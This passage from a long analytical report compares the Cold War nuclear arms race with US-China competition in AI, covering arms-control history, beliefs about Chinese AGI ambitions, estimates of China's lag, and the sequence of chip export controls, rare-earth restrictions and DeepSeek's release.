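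Brown's remark is also compatible with a slow Soviet reaction. Many of the missiles the Soviet Union deployed in the late 1960s may have been a response to the American build-up of 1961 and to the humiliation in Cuba. After the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that his country would never be caught like that again. Comparing the two sides' budgets year by year will miss a reaction that takes five years to appear.

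The two countries responded to each other most clearly in weapons design. The Soviet Union began to build missile defences in the 1960s, and the United States put several warheads on each missile to get past them. The Soviet Union began doing the same in 1974. The arms control official Paul C. Warnke called this "monkey see, monkey do" and compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), an account by his grandson, describes how he wanted the United States to suspend some of its programmes and continue the suspension only if Moscow also held back. Jervis recommended this kind of small, reversible test of a rival's intentions.

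### Generals, factories and politicians

Domestic interests explain some things that fear of the enemy does not, including why programmes continued after the threat that had justified them disappeared. The Air Force, which would own the new ICBMs, had the most alarming estimate of the missile gap, while the Army and Navy, which would lose money to the Air Force, were sceptical. Arms Control Wonk reports that McNamara wore himself out trying to restrain the services' demands for nuclear weapons. Congressman Les Aspin said on television in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, and never with the Soviet Union.

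Even arguments for fewer weapons could serve an institution. Just after Sputnik, analysts working for the Navy proposed a ceiling on the nuclear force. They said it should target only enemy cities, because trying to destroy the enemy's missiles would require unlimited numbers of weapons. Wohlstetter noticed that the same study predicted a growing role for the "old-fashioned" services, with their ships and soldiers. The Navy's interest in the proposal did not make the analysts wrong. The Air Force had an interest in the missile gap too, but it took evidence from satellites to show that its claims were wrong.

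On the Soviet side, the defence industry seems to have mattered more than any rivalry between services. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, concluded that Soviet leaders responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons depended mainly on the arms factories' need for steady production. This would explain the second half of Brown's complaint, because factories that had to keep making missiles would do so even when the Americans cut back.

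Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucracies mattered but doubted that they explained an arms race. The armed services compete for a limited budget with one another and with civilian departments, and some officials make their careers by cutting spending. So institutional interests can explain why a particular weapon survives, but not why total spending rises or falls. Explaining that requires knowing the state of the rivalry, the economy and the beliefs of the people in charge. An official American history of the strategic competition, completed in 1981, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no general law of action and reaction.

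### How the two countries came to accept limits

The first and most ambitious attempt to limit nuclear weapons came in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's fissile material and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, and each side thought the other was asking it to take the risk.

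*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects scholars' explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Growing hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics also weakened support for it. A freeze on AI development while the United States leads would meet the same objection that it locks in the leader's advantage, as Churchill's proposed naval holiday did.

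Governments then made little progress until the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two countries set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". It limited no weapons, but using it required no trust or concessions from either side, which is presumably why it came first. The AI incident channel that Washington announced in 2026 is a similarly modest step. In August 1963 the two countries, with Britain, also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

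Satellites extended the same approach to missiles. American satellites had been able to photograph Soviet bases without Soviet permission since 1960, and the Soviet Union soon had satellites of its own. Missile silos were easy to monitor this way because they take months to dig and do not move. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements that relied on satellite monitoring. The ABM Treaty allowed each country only two small missile defence sites. By signing it, Kosygin's government accepted limits on missile defence, an idea that had puzzled him at lunch in 1967. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each country also promised not to interfere with the satellites that the other used to check compliance.

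By then the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States and no longer had much to lose from a freeze. Hatz cites a similar argument that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

SALT I limited what satellites could see, and they could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose. The United States kept the same number of ICBMs but had about 2,200 warheads on them by the mid-1970s, roughly two for every launcher. The Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles, and its total stockpile more than doubled during the decade. According to Warnke, the Senate made a large programme of new American weapons a condition of approving SALT I. The two countries did not agree to let inspectors visit each other's bases until 1987, in a treaty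 abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stocks. More than a hundred countries eventually joined the 1972 convention banning them. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, but it then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

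Soviet leaders apparently believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too. This was another race against a rival who had dropped out, but this time the Soviets were the ones still racing. The episode weakens the case for trying to calm a rival by example, because the American government had dropped out as it said it would, and Soviet officials either did not believe it or did not care. The programme also employed tens of thousands of people, which gave them a strong reason to keep believing in the American threat.

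In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to treat an AI agreement as the Soviet Union treated its treaties. They argue that American courts and regulators would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would excuse Chinese companies. They add that inspectors could not tell a permitted AI system from a forbidden one.

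The Soviet Union violated both the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty, but the ABM violation was easier for other countries to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, so outsiders could not prove that the Soviet Union was cheating on a huge scale. The ABM violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. An American satellite found it in 1983, and after years of argument the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down.

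AI has something in common with both. The data centres that train frontier models are enormous, give off heat and use a lot of electricity, so a satellite can find them about as easily as a missile silo. But what happens inside them is as hard to judge from outside as the work of a biological laboratory. An agreement on the size or number of data centres would therefore be closer to SALT, while an agreement on how companies may use their models would be closer to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. A limit on data centres would also share SALT's flaw with warheads if better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

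### What the nuclear case offers AI

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Most of the scholars agree that the competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, though its military part could become one. They repeatedly note that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software, changes quickly and is led by private companies, and because nothing like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real.

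Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, because much of its value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some writers have adapted to suggest that rivals could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It also shows what to avoid. Toby Ord, for example, cites the spies at Los Alamos to argue that an AI developer can't rely on secrecy to preserve a lead that it would later use to work on safety. Finally, the bold plans of 1946 make it respectable to discuss bold plans for AI.

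This fairly describes how scholars use the analogy, but it can't show whether the analogy leads them to good conclusions. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, so the scholars in her sample had already found the history worth using. A precedent that makes more ideas respectable also makes bad ones respectable. The Manhattan Project has inspired proposals for both international control and a national sprint.

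In the nuclear arms race, the Soviet Union trailed by almost every measure until about 1970, yet in the late 1950s many Americans sincerely believed that the United States was behind. Two rivals can both believe they are behind, and both may then feel entitled to hurry. AI makes it easier for both to believe this, because Americans can point to China's power stations and the Chinese can point to America's chips.

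The alarm benefited the Air Force, missile manufacturers and Kennedy's campaign. But Szilard and Ellsberg had little to gain from it and were at least as frightened as those who benefited. Checking whether an AI expert has a financial interest in a race is sensible, but a similar check would not have flagged Szilard or Ellsberg.

Fear of an enemy shaped the US nuclear build-up more than it is likely to shape AI development. Warheads have no civilian market, so without an enemy the United States would have had little reason to make them, and hardly any government would have spent so much on the Manhattan Project in peacetime. AI companies, by contrast, have plenty of civilian customers. A mistaken belief about China could still do harm by prompting a government crash programme or persuading officials to drop safeguards.

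The nuclear rivalry ended without a nuclear war, and the number of warheads fell steeply after the Cold War. Satellites, which had been in development before the missile gap became an issue, helped make this possible. Governments have no equally good way to tell how far a rival's AI has advanced. They can count buildings and chips, read published research and test the models that companies release, but they must guess at the rest, much as the Air Force did in 1958.

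## What each side believes about the other's AI

Satellites cannot photograph AI models, so the American and Chinese governments act largely on what they believe about each other. Many Americans in government and business believe that China is racing to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Many Chinese officials believe that Washington wants to hold their country back. The evidence for the Chinese belief is better, mainly because American officials and company heads have said much of it themselves.

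### What Americans fear

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, which it described as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That is a reason to want AGI first whether or not China is trying to build it, but a crash programme is much harder to justify if no other country has one.

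In January 2025 Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that the proposal had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed with the commission that the United States must lead in AGI, but argued that the Apollo programme, which drew on the whole of society, would be a better model.

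President Biden's advisers had already taken AGI seriously. According to Transformer, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea became popular in Washington that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's officials said in private that they had calculated every move to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this concern as replacing a worry in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI.

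The Trump administration is less united. Trump writes that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's. By that definition, China could be a dangerous competitor even if it had no interest in superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had asked for a Manhattan Project, published a similar warning in March 2026. *Two Loops* argues that China's factories and its open AI models, which anyone can download, strengthen each other, because cheap models spread quickly through manufacturing, logistics and robotics.

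Company heads tend to describe the danger in political terms. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states such as China do. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In these statements, the three executives address who should be first but not what China is building.

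Dodge and Hochberg, in their July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, go further and claim to know what Beijing intends. They argue that China would want AI arms control because it plans to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Any trailing country would have the second motive. For the first, they rely on China's record in trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, none of which involved a Chinese promise about AI. Their argument also leaves Beijing no way to look sincere, since they take its support for limits as a plan to cheat and its refusal would be unlikely to reassure them. According to a note, Anthropic's Claude model wrote most of their section on the current state of AI, so that section's facts need checking against other sources.

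### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when the State Council set that goal for 2030. In October 2018 Xi ordered the country to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But a government can want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence, and China's more recent documents are mostly about putting AI to use.

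In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI development should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications. The State Council's AI+ plan, published that August, sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer notes that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but sets no date or budget. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outdoes people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

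China's spending also suggests that it is not racing to superintelligence. A state that wanted to get there first would probably gather its scarce advanced chips in one or two places, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American method of building ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, think true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

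In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree that China is not racing yet, at least in public. The story could still be true, because the Chinese government would be unlikely to announce a secret programme, and most public claims about one would naturally come from American officials who suspected it.

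Chinese companies' statements and spending plans are real evidence of Chinese ambition. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. Because these companies would build it, their aims matter at least as much as a planning document. But they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

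The Chinese state is also funding AI and protecting it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the AI industry, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice suggests that Beijing regards their knowledge as a strategic asset. The money is for the whole industry, so it fits the policy of spreading AI through the economy at least as well as it fits a rush to build superintelligence.

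The military evidence is similar. According to Fox News, the commission's 2025 report to Congress warned of new AI-driven warfare systems alongside China's rapid nuclear build-up. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Around four of the break-ins succeeded. The campaign shows that Chinese agencies will use AI against foreign targets, but neither it nor a drone that finds its own targets requires superintelligence.

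Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, thinks China does not concentrate on applications by choice. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the heads of China's top AI laboratories had been complaining about their lack of computing power, and that some said they might never catch up. He said Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, sees the strategy as a sensible response to the same shortage, since China has strong industry, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers.

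If Remler is right, a China with enough chips might join the race that Americans already fear. If Beijing is uninterested in superintelligence, more chips would go mostly into factories and offices. While chips are scarce, China would behave the same way under either explanation. The behavior of Chinese laboratories as their supply improves would help distinguish the two, as would a government decision to pool chips or to stop companies from publishing their models. A country that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would have little reason to give its best models away. Dodge and Hochberg explain the giveaways differently, arguing that free Chinese models damage the business of American companies.

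Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, says that people in Washington wonder whether China's talk of AI applications hides "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Nobody can rule this out, but such a programme would need huge numbers of the chips that Chinese companies say they lack, along with many of the country's best engineers. The evidence up to late 2026 supports the claims that Chinese companies want AGI and that Beijing wants AI for its economy and army, but not the claim that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence.

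### What Chinese officials fear

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

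Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing is setting the trap. They say China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control, which is hard to reconcile with what its delegation did in Geneva. They could answer that Beijing prefers rules it writes itself, such as those it hopes to shape through the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in July 2025. That may be so, but Washington also prefers its own rules. Each government may want limits that would mainly bind the other, as Britain did when it offered Germany a naval holiday.

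Sullivan also offered a more innocent explanation for Geneva. He said Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, and found talk of losing control of it rather abstract. If they did not believe in the danger, better evidence of it should have persuaded them, whereas if suspicion was the main obstacle, such evidence would have changed little and easing the chip controls might have helped. The reaction to Mythos in 2026 somewhat favours disbelief as the explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the model alarmed both governments and led them to explore new talks while many of the controls were still in place.

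Chinese officials have good reason to think that the chip controls aim to hold their country back. Washington justified the controls mainly by the danger of military use, but the remarks Axios reported show that Biden's officials also wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first. Dodge and Hochberg, who do not speak for the government, recommend "denying capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible". But Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington is not always racing either.

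The idea that every American proposal is a trap for China has less support. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, but the agreement shows that they can reach one despite their suspicion. The Trump administration also showed little interest in limits of any kind until the spring of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to lure China into them.

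American talk of a race may be changing opinion in China. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but a self-fulfilling fear would begin this way, with cautious people on the other side losing arguments at home.

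*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026), an opinion piece published after the September summit in the Chinese state-run weekly Beijing Review, makes a related complaint. It describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and the Chinese advances that follow persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. Paraná admits that the rivalry is real and that neither country is likely to stop competing. But nearly all his examples of race rhetoric are American, and a state-run Chinese magazine has an obvious reason to publish an account in which the United States started the rivalry.

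### How far behind is China?

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combined the results of many tests into a single index, then measured how long it took a Chinese model to match each score that an American model had reached. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

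A seven-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If ability on some task doubles every year, a country seven months behind would have about two-thirds of the leader's ability, but only about 30 per cent if ability doubles every four months. So if progress sped up, the follower could stay seven months behind while the gap in ability grew.

Epoch can compare only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic at first kept Mythos from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers, and any company may have an unreleased model that is better than its public ones. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the true gap is wider than the index suggests. Rendall and colleagues also describe current measurements of AI ability as imprecise and often measuring the wrong thing, and a model can do well on a familiar test but badly at real work.

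In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. It could let a company follow closely behind the leader at a fraction of the cost, but would help less in overtaking it, because there would be no better model to copy. A gap of a few months might therefore be weak evidence of how China would do if American companies stopped releasing their models.

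The gap looks larger in money and chips than in test scores. In May 2026 Sheehan put OpenAI's value near $800 billion and that of the leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion each. A company with a model nearly as good as its rival's but a fraction of the chips can run fewer copies of it, serve fewer customers, and try fewer ideas for the next model.

A government that wanted to count its rival's AI, the way governments counted dreadnoughts and missile silos, would first have to decide what to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with what Dodge and Hochberg call "no inspectable change in inventory". Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run a copy elsewhere, so a model, unlike a battleship, can be in several places at once. Even chips can be used from another country. Reuters found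 at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services, so a count of the chips in China would miss some of what China uses.

The surprise over DeepSeek shows how poorly outsiders could judge the gap between American and Chinese AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a model that competed with some of the best American ones and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. A week later, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. Investors had strong reasons to follow Chinese AI closely, and much of what they needed to know was public. Intelligence analysts probably know more, but they face the same difficulties and must also consider that the rival may be hiding something.

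### Who gains from the alarm?

In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026) traces how technology companies have used the story of a race with China, and a co-author summarised the findings for Transformer.

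Some companies that warned about China's AI wanted military contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. James Lewis, counting private investment for CEPA, found almost the reverse. The two men may have been counting different things, but a member of Congress who heard only Wang would have been wrong about which country was spending more. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

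Other companies wanted fewer rules. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it to support every request, including one for looser copyright law. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist who wanted to stop states from passing their own AI laws because a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support.

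The political scientist Jack Snyder explained in *Myths of Empire* (1991) how such groups can mislead a whole country. A shipyard or an army gains much from an aggressive policy that costs each taxpayer little, so it lobbies harder than they do. It also knows more about the supposed threat than the people it is trying to persuade. Several groups may then trade support until each gets its own programme, and the country takes on more than any of them wanted. In Germany before 1914, such a deal gave industrialists a fleet and landowners grain tariffs. The groups may come to believe their own propaganda, or find that the public believes it too firmly for them to back down.

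AI companies fit much of this description. They are few and rich, and they know more about frontier models than most officials do. But Snyder thought exaggeration was less dangerous where interested groups compete and have to argue in public. American technology companies disagree sharply about China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each can expose weak points in the other's case, but both companies have less reason to question the race itself, because they use it to justify what they want.

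The companies that build frontier AI may be right despite their interests, and they are among the few organisations able to judge how good a Chinese model is. People who play down the danger have interests too. Nvidia earns more if Washington relaxes, and Beijing could win concessions by claiming to be behind. The Los Angeles Times sees this pattern in Beijing's recent diplomacy with Washington. Hochberg, who wants the United States to go as fast as possible, has founded several semiconductor companies. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research centres that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy.

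It is better to test each claim against the evidence we would expect if it were true. A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that began by 2017 should have left some trace in budgets, chip purchases or the movements of scientists by now, and none has come to light. The heads of Chinese laboratories say they are short of chips, and their companies' spending is consistent with that, although the claim also suits some of the Americans who repeat it because it suggests that the controls are working.

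## Moves and countermoves between Washington and Beijing

The dates of the two governments' moves help show how much fear of each other drove them. If China restricts a mineral ten days after a new American rule and lifts the restriction when Washington suspends the rule, China is almost certainly reacting to the rule. Other moves look like replies only because they came later.

In the table, a reaction is a response to something specific that the other country did. Parallel steps happen when both countries pursue the same goal for their own reasons. A step has domestic causes if it would probably have happened whatever the other country did.

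| Date | Move | Stated reason | What the other side did next | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Growth, security and foreign competition | Congress created a commission on AI in 2018 | Parallel |
| March 2021 | The US commission publishes its final report | China could overtake the United States within a decade | China adopted a five-year plan that month with AI among its top priorities | Parallel |
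| October 2022 | US restricts AI chips and chipmaking machines | Chinese military use | China complained to the World Trade Organization and spent more on chips | Reaction |
| July 2023 | China requires licences to export gallium and germanium | National security | US tightened its chip controls in October, for other reasons | Reaction |
| December 2024 | US restricts fast memory for AI chips | Chinese military use | China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US the next day | Reaction |
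| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Research and business | US restricted a weaker Nvidia chip in April | Domestic |
| April and October 2025 | China restricts rare earths | National security | US agreed to truces | Reaction |
| December 2025 | US allows sales of Nvidia's H200 | American jobs and revenue | Chinese companies ordered few | Domestic |
| April 2026 | White House accuses Chinese actors of copying models | Theft of American technology | The two presidents still met in May | Reaction |
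| November 2026 | US restricts the renting of chips abroad | Closing a loophole | Two Chinese ministries objected | Mixed |

Both governments give national security as the reason for almost everything, so the stated reasons are less informative than the timing.

### Plans and warnings, 2017-2022

China's 2017 AI plan described the technology as a new focus of international competition. It came nine months after the Obama White House published an AI research strategy, and two months after a program from Google's DeepMind beat the world's best Go player, who was Chinese. So American progress influenced the plan, but China was not responding to a hostile act.

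In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also wanted Japan and the Netherlands to help keep the best chipmaking machines from China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went further and said the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Washington imposed its first broad chip controls three weeks later.

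Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead over China, which went beyond the official aim of keeping American technology from China's military. China could in principle ease worries about military use, for example by letting the American government inspect the buyers. But inspections would not satisfy a government that wanted the largest possible lead, because any Chinese progress would be a reason for more controls.

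### From chip controls to Chinese chips and back

The October 2022 controls covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another, as they must when thousands of them train a frontier model together. The controls also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chips and went on selling them to China under new names. A year later Washington rewrote the limits to include those chips, so Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20.

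China spent more on making its own chips. The state's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. In August 2023 the Chinese technology company Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, despite Washington's efforts to stop SMIC from making such chips. American policy had begun by keeping American chips out of China, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department discouraged other countries from buying Chinese ones by warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law.

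Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements", according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek said it trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 chips of similar computing power, so the estimated limit is little more than a third of that number.

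The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago if it starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The government had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export control office had supported a bill to let it restrict these rentals, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do so.

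The rule answered Chinese workarounds, but American politics probably influenced its timing. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned days earlier in a scandal over alleged Chinese spying and chip smuggling. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions that Congress would soon examine the administration's handling of smuggling.

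This sequence looks more like an ordinary escalation spiral, in which each precaution gives the other side a real reason for its next one, than a self-fulfilling fear. A self-fulfilling fear begins with a false belief, but the official reason for the 2022 controls was largely true. That June, CSET had reported that nearly all the AI chips it could identify in public Chinese military purchase records were American designs. Some officials also feared that China would reach AGI first. The evidence for a Chinese state programme to do so is weak, but even if that fear was unfounded, it has not fulfilled itself. China responded to the controls by building chip factories, and no crash programme for AGI has come to light.

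China would probably have tried to make its own chips anyway. Its 2015 industrial plan already aimed for self-sufficiency, Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, and by July 2022 SMIC was making chips nearly as advanced as the one in Huawei's phone. This does not show what China would have done without any American pressure, because Washington had refused to let Intel supply several Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015 and had almost destroyed the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 by cutting off American parts.

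The Chinese chip programme lacked willing customers. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that in 2020 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about 16 per cent of the chips the country used. The official goal for 2025 was 70 per cent. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with better software. US export controls cut off the best of these chips and made it risky to depend on the rest. This gave private companies a reason to join a drive for self-sufficiency that the controls probably did not create.

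The pattern of a self-fulfilling fear fits somewhat better if the fear is China's. Chinese planners feared that foreign governments would cut off their supply of chips, so they subsidised a domestic industry. The Trump administration cited those subsidies to justify tariffs in 2018, and the large cut-off came four years later. By then the fear was accurate, partly because of how China had responded to it. But it had some basis from the start, as the refusal over Intel's chips shows.

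### Rare earths

China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes China's 2025 controls on them as a response to American tariffs, while Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ* describes them as a response to new American export restrictions. Both can be right, because China acted twice. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths two days after Trump announced his tariffs. On 29 September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by those already on it, and on 9 October China announced much wider controls.

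Each government then eased some of its recent measures. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended its October controls and Washington delayed the blacklist rule for a year, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, and the United States lowered some tariffs. This fits the spiral model, in which governments answer pressure with pressure and concessions with concessions. But China had also learned that its threat worked, which is a danger of making concessions under the deterrence model.

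The United States reacted much as China had to the chip controls, since each country now had a reason to do without a supply that the other had used against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Financial Times that Beijing had made "a real mistake" by alerting everyone to the danger, Euro2day reports. He expected the United States to have other suppliers within one to two years. That was still some way off a year later, in September 2026, when Washington was still working with Beijing to return shipments of rare earths to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News.

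### DeepSeek and the distillation charges

DeepSeek's R1 was a company's product, and nothing suggests that the Chinese government timed its release to answer an American move. Trump called it "a wake-up call" for American industry. Supporters of the chip controls said it showed that the controls had loopholes, since DeepSeek had trained on a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Opponents said Chinese engineers had learned to use chips more efficiently because they had fewer of them. Both explanations could be true, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the two explanations support opposite policies, which may be why Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

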